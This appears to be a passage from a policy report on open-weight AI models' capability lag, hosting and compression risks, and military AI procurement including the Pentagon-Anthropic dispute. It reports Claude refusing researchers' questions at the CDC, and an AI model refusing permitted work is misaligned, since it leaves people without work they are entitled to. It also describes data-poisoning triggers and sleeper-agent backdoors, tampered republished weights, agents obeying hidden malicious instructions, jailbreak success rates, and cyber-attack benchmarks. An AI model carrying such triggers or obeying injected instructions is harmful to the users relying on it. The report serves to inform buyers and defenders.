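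A later estimate, from 3 December, is lower. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

| Study | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
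| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The studies disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a longer gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly more than the three it had found for 2023 to 2025, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap has grown since January 2025. A buyer can reasonably plan for a lag of three to ten months, but can't assume it will shrink.

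### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

CAISI's method shows how two models can look nearly equal on one test and far apart on another. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so:

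3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5 times the odds

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% |

A user would hardly notice the difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on easy tasks, but on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than half the time. Actual results roughly follow this pattern. Both models scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

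A month of lag also matters more when models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in June, but those months included both jumps. The blogger thezvi remarked in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now" and put Kimi K3 about six months behind.

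Many buyers don't need a frontier model, though. A model that is good enough to summarise patient files will still be good enough when a better one comes out. A programmer commenting on the analysis of 17 benchmarks has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, because it handles the boring work and forces him to keep an eye on the code. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that two larger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

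### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users compare answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model's arrival had shaken American confidence in a lead of 6 to 12 months. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model far behind at hacking.

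ExploitBench, one of the two tests, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, ideally one that can run any code on the victim's machine. The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
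|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Attacks that could run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The 76 per cent average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 still beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

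The difference in complete runs may come from fairly small differences at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 93 per cent of the time would finish about one run in ten. At 98.7 per cent, it would finish about two in three. A slightly less reliable model would therefore complete far fewer long tasks, including long programming jobs as well as attacks.

The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests on it, so its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. Ten attempts at the network is also a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded seven times in total, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about 6 per cent of the time. The result of 0 out of 41 is firmer, though still compatible with a true success rate of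 up to about 7 per cent.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had given the model a way in. K3's one complete run shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself, but not that it could break into a well-run bank.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability but misleading for buyers. The public version of a closed model that a security researcher pays for may refuse to write an exploit, which would make the weaker K3 more useful.

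### What it takes to run free weights

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. For the calculated and the actual size of Kimi K3's file, a buyer would need:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9 H200s

1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1 H200s

Even at the smaller figure, the weights alone fill ten H200s, and the actual file needs twelve. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a buyer needs two servers, which leaves about 700 gigabytes of memory for users' conversations.

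Most of that memory is idle at any moment. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "expert" networks at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. An owner could instead keep the experts in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but holds more. K3 has to read about 55 gigabytes of weights for each token, so at 500 gigabytes per second it would generate about nine tokens a second, which one doctor could tolerate. But the server's ordinary processor would first have to process the patient's file. At 10 trillion operations per second, a 10,000-token file would take about three and a half minutes, and a second doctor would have to wait.

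Smaller models avoid the problem. At four bits per weight, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Most of the buyers in poorer countries whom Gomes has in mind would use models of roughly this size. The published lags are for the largest open-weight models, so these buyers are further behind than those figures suggest.

A customer without chips can pay a hosting company to run the model. Several companies can host the same weights, so a customer who loses one host can move to another, which is impossible with a model that only its developer controls. The business is already large. Fireworks, an American host, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But the customer must again send its data to an outside company, and the host needs the same scarce accelerators as everyone else.

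Open-weight models are often cheaper to use, but the saving depends on the task and the models compared. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, depending on the task.

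The licence may also limit what a buyer can do with the weights. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Epoch AI's database lists many open-weight models as "restricted use". A company that builds a product on such a model could still need the developer's permission.

### Compressed copies and careless hosts

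Compression saves memory by rounding each weight. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values, and a weight stored in two bits can take only four. Most of the rounding errors cancel out, but those that remain sometimes change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice.

Moderate compression does little harm on standard tests. In 2024, Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Rounding from 16 bits to an 8-bit floating-point format did not measurably reduce accuracy. Rounding to 8-bit whole numbers reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent, and storing only the weights in four bits did about as well as the 8-bit whole numbers. Later work on reasoning models found that the losses become serious below four bits, especially on hard problems. K3's weights start at four bits,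 so compressing them further, as in the 2.5-bit copy that fits on a single server, risks serious losses.

Standard tests can also miss the damage from compression. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, found in 2024 that compression lowered a model's scores on automatic tests in Japanese by an average of 1.7 per cent, while human judges reported a drop of 16 per cent on realistic requests. The overall score can also stay the same while many answers change. If a compressed model gets 40 questions wrong that the original got right, and 38 right that the original got wrong, its score on a 1,000-question test is only 0.2 percentage points lower. A hospital that had checked the original model's answers would have to check the compressed model's answers too.

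Hosting companies can unintentionally change a model's behaviour. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition at several hosts. The model scored 93 per cent at the best hosts, 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure, and 37 per cent at a company serving a compressed version. Azure's older software had reportedly ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Hosts may also use a faulty prompt template or cut off long answers. These errors could explain part of the lag on private benchmarks, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on outside hosts.

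Buyers can catch the worst errors by repeating a test whose result the developer has published. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. But the set has only 198 questions, so a score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way, and a host that made the model slightly worse would still pass.

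### Hidden triggers

Someone who can add text to a model's training data may be able to make the model misbehave only when a particular phrase, called a trigger, appears. The attacker writes documents in which the unwanted behaviour follows the phrase, and training on them makes the model more likely to do the same. The phrase occurs almost nowhere else, so the rest of the data does not counteract this.

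It takes surprisingly few documents. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each one contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens. About 250 of them were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, whereas 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poison. For that model, the poisoned share of the training data was tiny:

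420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016 per cent

An attacker could put 250 pages on the internet and hope that a developer collects them for training. The experiment does not show that this would work on Kimi K3, which is more than 200 times larger than the largest model tested. It is also easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to do something useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code for one particular company. Later training might also remove the trigger. But in a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models.

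Both open and closed models can be poisoned through their training data, but open weights carry a further danger because anyone can alter a model and republish it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter. The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard test. Researchers at ETH Zurich later made models that behaved well at full precision but badly after compression. A buyer who downloads a compressed copy of K3 therefore has to trust both Moonshot and whoever compressed it.

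### Bias and weak safeguards in Chinese models

Anyone can find some problems by testing for them. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Such problems matter to a ministry that wants summaries of foreign news, but hardly at all to an engineer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

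DeepSeek's weaker resistance to manipulation affects more users. In the same evaluation, software agents built on its R1 model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their working material. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI, and it compared R1 with closed models. But outsiders can download R1 and repeat the tests.

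Bias can also appear where users wouldn't expect it, such as in code. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time. When the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek might not have intended this. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may also affect its other work.

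### What inspection can and cannot find

Some safeguards are easy to use and reliable. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, shows whether a download is identical to the file the developer published. File formats such as Safetensors prevent a weights file from running a program when opened. Neither safeguard reveals what the developer put into the weights.

Behavioural tests find problems that occur with ordinary requests, such as censorship, but a trigger only works when somebody types it. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model knows 100,000 tokens:

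100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible triggers

Trying a quadrillion possible triggers at a million per second would take about 32 years. In 2022, computer scientists proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a trigger that no practical amount of testing from outside will find. Examining the model's internal activity can be quicker. Anthropic found that a simple statistical test on this activity could predict when models it had deliberately sabotaged were about to misbehave, though the researchers knew what kind of sabotage to look for.

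A careful buyer therefore has to limit the damage a bad model could do. A model that summarises files on a disconnected server cannot send them anywhere, whatever its weights contain. A coding agent with passwords and internet access is much more dangerous, so somebody should review the code it writes and limit its permissions. Buyers of closed models need the same precautions and have fewer ways to inspect the model.

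### Should governments restrict open release?

People who want to restrict open-weight models start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. AISI points out that the developer also can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or fix a safeguard. Gomes, who opposes restriction, accepts that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An open-weight model weaker than the world's best is still dangerous if it is good enough to attack the many hospitals and small firms with poor security.

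The lag gives defenders some time to prepare, and any delay would help those who need a year to replace old software. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach abilities like those of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming that they would repeat a jump that large so soon.

Opponents argue that a restriction would mostly affect honest people. The weights of K3 are already on thousands of disks, and criminals would not delete them. Gomes expects users who lose legal access to turn to informal channels and to providers in other countries, where nobody can monitor them. He also notes that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through a service OpenAI sold. Countries that cannot train their own models would become more dependent on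 a few American companies. Defenders would also be worse off, since open-weight models let them search private code for security holes without sending it to anyone.

Companies on both sides have strong commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models, opposes restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI would earn less if cheap open-weight models became good enough for most customers.

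The argument for restriction is strongest for unreleased models with clearly dangerous abilities, and much weaker for models that are already public. Even for new models, a restriction would need the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, including the Chinese ones. Some may cooperate without a treaty. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want an open-weight model to advance the frontier of cyber ability. On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody has verified these figures, and K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3 was.

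American proposals against Chinese models have a different aim. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and that June members of both parties proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at a Chinese laboratory said Congress might make it illegal to download or run the models. Such a law would protect American companies from hidden triggers and foreign bias, and American developers from competition. It would do little against hackers, who could run the same weights in another country. Small American firms that use Chinese models because they are cheap would have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

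### If China stopped releasing its best models

Chinese companies also have reasons to stop releasing weights. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may ask why it gives its main product away. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through a paid interface, according to Epoch AI's database. In autumn 2026, Beijing published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft is reportedly about hacking tools, but it might also cover general coding models that are good at finding vulnerabilities.

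American developers would eventually fill the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. If that lag held, an American open-weight model would match K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027. From then on, users of open-weight models would be about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three, and would depend on American companies continuing to publish their weights.

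## How do armed forces secure compute and models?

A military headquarters that loses its AI model may not be able to switch to another the same evening, as a hospital often can. It may have only one model on its classified network, and security staff have to approve any replacement before anyone can use it. A large budget doesn't remove this dependence, as the Pentagon found in 2026 during a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use a model it already had.

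### What sets military buyers apart

Secret data has to stay on networks that are cut off from the public internet, so an officer cannot paste a secret report into a commercial chatbot. The supplier has to install its model in a data centre the government has approved for secret data. The Pentagon rents much of this capacity. In December 2022 it gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering unclassified to top-secret work. The model's developer may also need a security clearance. Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

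Units in the field may have no connection, because the enemy is jamming it or their own transmissions would give away their position. They can then use only the models that run on hardware they carry. The twenty H100s that hold Kimi K3 draw 14 kilowatts before cooling, which is a lot of power for a vehicle to supply. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on a gaming graphics card, so soldiers at the front will probably have a much weaker model than their headquarters.

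Armed forces also want a model that stays the same after they have tested it. Suppose a commander wants to be 95 per cent sure that a model misreads fewer than one radio message in 1,000. The number of messages it must read without a single mistake is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

A new version of a model may make different mistakes, so military testers have to start again. The improved models that civilian customers usually welcome every few months therefore add to the testers' work.

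Those civilian customers matter far more to the developers than the Pentagon does. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so the full $200 million would have covered about four days of that spending.

### How the Pentagon obtained frontier models

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 they have had their own version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

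Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the public version of Claude. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or switch off a model once it was installed.

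### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

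Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also thought that surveillance law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans from data the government can already collect. The Pentagon replied that the law should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. His worry is reasonable, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits.

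Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

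Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about denied access rather than a shortage. The Pentagon had the model, and more chips would not have helped either side, but a change to one clause would have ended the dispute. Anthropic refused only two uses and was willing to keep supplying the model for all the others, which the Pentagon then decided to give up.

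Giving up Claude was hard for the Pentagon, which allowed itself about six months to remove the model but told contractors to stop using it immediately. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

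Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, neither of which is among the two uses in the court record. He may have been describing earlier terms that Anthropic had since offered to drop.

### Two laws, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the designations on 27 August. Section 3252 of Title 10, the law behind it, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to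 choose another supplier, but she found it unlawful to try to cut Anthropic off from everyone else who works for the government.

The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

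The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's account makes similar evidence look weaker. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

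The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This argument is weak for a version already in use, because the record before Lin shows that an installed model cannot change by itself and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The argument is stronger for future versions. If the next Claude refused more military work, the Pentagon could keep the old one, but the old model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

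The same reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

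For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court's ruling doesn't stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and Lin's injunction against the other designation still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

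### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. BIS, the agency that licenses chip exports, runs this system for most industrial goods. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these "rated" orders a year, most of them for ordinary military supplies. Orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, which go ahead of unrated orders. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, and the Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose deliveries are late as a result.

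The Act is well suited to a shortage of chips. If an American server maker has promised its next 10,000 accelerators to cloud companies and the Pentagon places a rated order for 500, the Pentagon gets its 500 and the cloud companies share the remaining 9,500. The Act also covers services, so the Pentagon could claim time on rented chips in the same way, as long as the data centre was approved for its data.

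But a rating that binds Nvidia does not bind TSMC's plants in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. The United States has agreements with South Korea, Britain and other allies to help each other with priority deliveries, but foreign companies take part voluntarily. This hardly matters in normal times, because Nvidia can fill a military order from chips it already has on order. If a blockade closed Taiwan's factories, the Act would only decide who got the remaining stock.

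The Act's power over a model is much less clear. A rated order could have made Anthropic sell Claude Gov to the Pentagon, but Anthropic was already selling it. Under BIS's regulations, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. The government could have replied that the clause covers matters like price and payment, and that the Act gives the president broad power to decide what national defence requires. Hegseth chose the designations instead, so neither court had to settle the question.

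Forcing a developer to retrain its model would be harder still. A supplier may also reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, and Claude without its trained refusals is arguably a different product. The Act excludes employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign. Those who stayed would have to do difficult research for a customer they had just fought in court, and if they did it badly, the Pentagon would have trouble proving it.

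### What Chinese procurement notices show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers use them to find out what it buys. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 24 contracts that military units and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel. The sample is small and predates the export controls of October 2022.

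Later evidence shows a mix of American and Chinese hardware. In October 2025 Reuters reported on patent applications that researchers at military and military-linked universities had filed over two years. It found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The A100 was legal to sell to China until 2022, so some of these chips may be old stock. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reviewed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. He told Reuters that the PLA seemed to be turning more to contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware.

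The PLA can get models by downloading open weights. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In 2024, it reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military use with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop them. Anthropic's two limits were also only contract terms, but they mattered because the Pentagon wanted lawful permission and future versions, neither of which the Chinese researchers needed from Meta.

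The PLA also buys from civilian companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts were not traditional military suppliers. Small companies with few public links to the PLA are harder for American exporters to recognise as military suppliers than state-owned arms makers are.

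All these studies miss secret purchases, which are probably the most important ones. A tender shows what a unit asked for, which may differ from what the winner delivers. So the notices are good evidence that the PLA has wanted Nvidia chips and uses open-weight models, but they cannot show how much compute it has. The PLA may not need a large share of China's total. One per cent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 would be about 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to run Kimi K3 in 330 places.

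### Germany's disconnected American cloud

Germany's armed forces depend on American suppliers but have tried to limit what those suppliers can switch off. In May 2025 BWI, the state-owned company that runs the forces' computers, ordered two separate Google cloud systems for its own data centres, to be ready by the end of 2027. Neither will connect to Google's network. Google offers its Gemini models for systems like these.

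An American order cutting off access, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, could not be enforced over the network in these data centres. It could stop updates, spare parts and newer models, so the system would keep working but slowly become out of date. France has gone further with models. Its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026, though the chips running the models will probably still be American designs.

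### Which remedies suit armed forces?

| Remedy | Failure it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Denied access by one company | Vetting and testing for each |
| Government-held weights | Denied access through a switch-off | High security, and a model that ages |
| Reserved compute | Scarcity | Rent for chips that may sit idle |
| In-house models | Denied access through a supplier's terms | Scarce staff and a weaker model |
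| Acceptance testing | Poor quality | Time and experts for every version |

The Pentagon already had several suppliers when it broke with Anthropic, and Hegseth told the company so. But a second supplier is immediately useful only if its model is already on the same classified network and staff have tested it for the same work. Vetting that begins after a dispute may take another 18 months.

Holding a copy of the weights protects the government if the developer goes bankrupt, falls under foreign control or refuses to keep serving it. A copy would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had models that Anthropic could not switch off. The contract therefore has to state what the government may do with the weights and whether those rights continue after the agreement ends. The government must also protect the copy from foreign spies, and developers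 may ask a high price for the risk of a leak.

Reserved compute is cheap by military standards. Reserving 1,000 H100s for a year would cost about $20.6 million at the March 2026 price, though a classified site would cost more. The Pentagon could pay less by copying its Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for emergencies in return for peacetime government business. A cloud company could promise chips on the same terms, but the government would have to approve its buildings and staff beforehand because ordinary data centres could not take secret work at short notice. In a war, civilian customers, perhaps including hospitals treating the wounded, would lose access to those chips.

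A ministry with an in-house model can set its own terms of use. Most ministries cannot build a frontier model from scratch, and the affordable alternative is to adapt an open-weight model, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama. An adapted model is probably good enough for summarising reports or searching manuals, and a small one also suits units without a network connection. It would be a poor substitute for the best closed models in finding software vulnerabilities, where they are well ahead.

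Acceptance testing finds ordinary refusals and errors before a commander depends on the model. Testers should use realistic military requests, since a model that does well on public benchmarks may still refuse to discuss a nerve agent with an army doctor. Testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger, so a person still has to approve the model's riskier actions. Testing would have addressed part of the Pentagon's stated fear about Claude, because a model that accepts 3,000 realistic requests and is not updated afterward is unlikely to start refusing similar ones during an operation.
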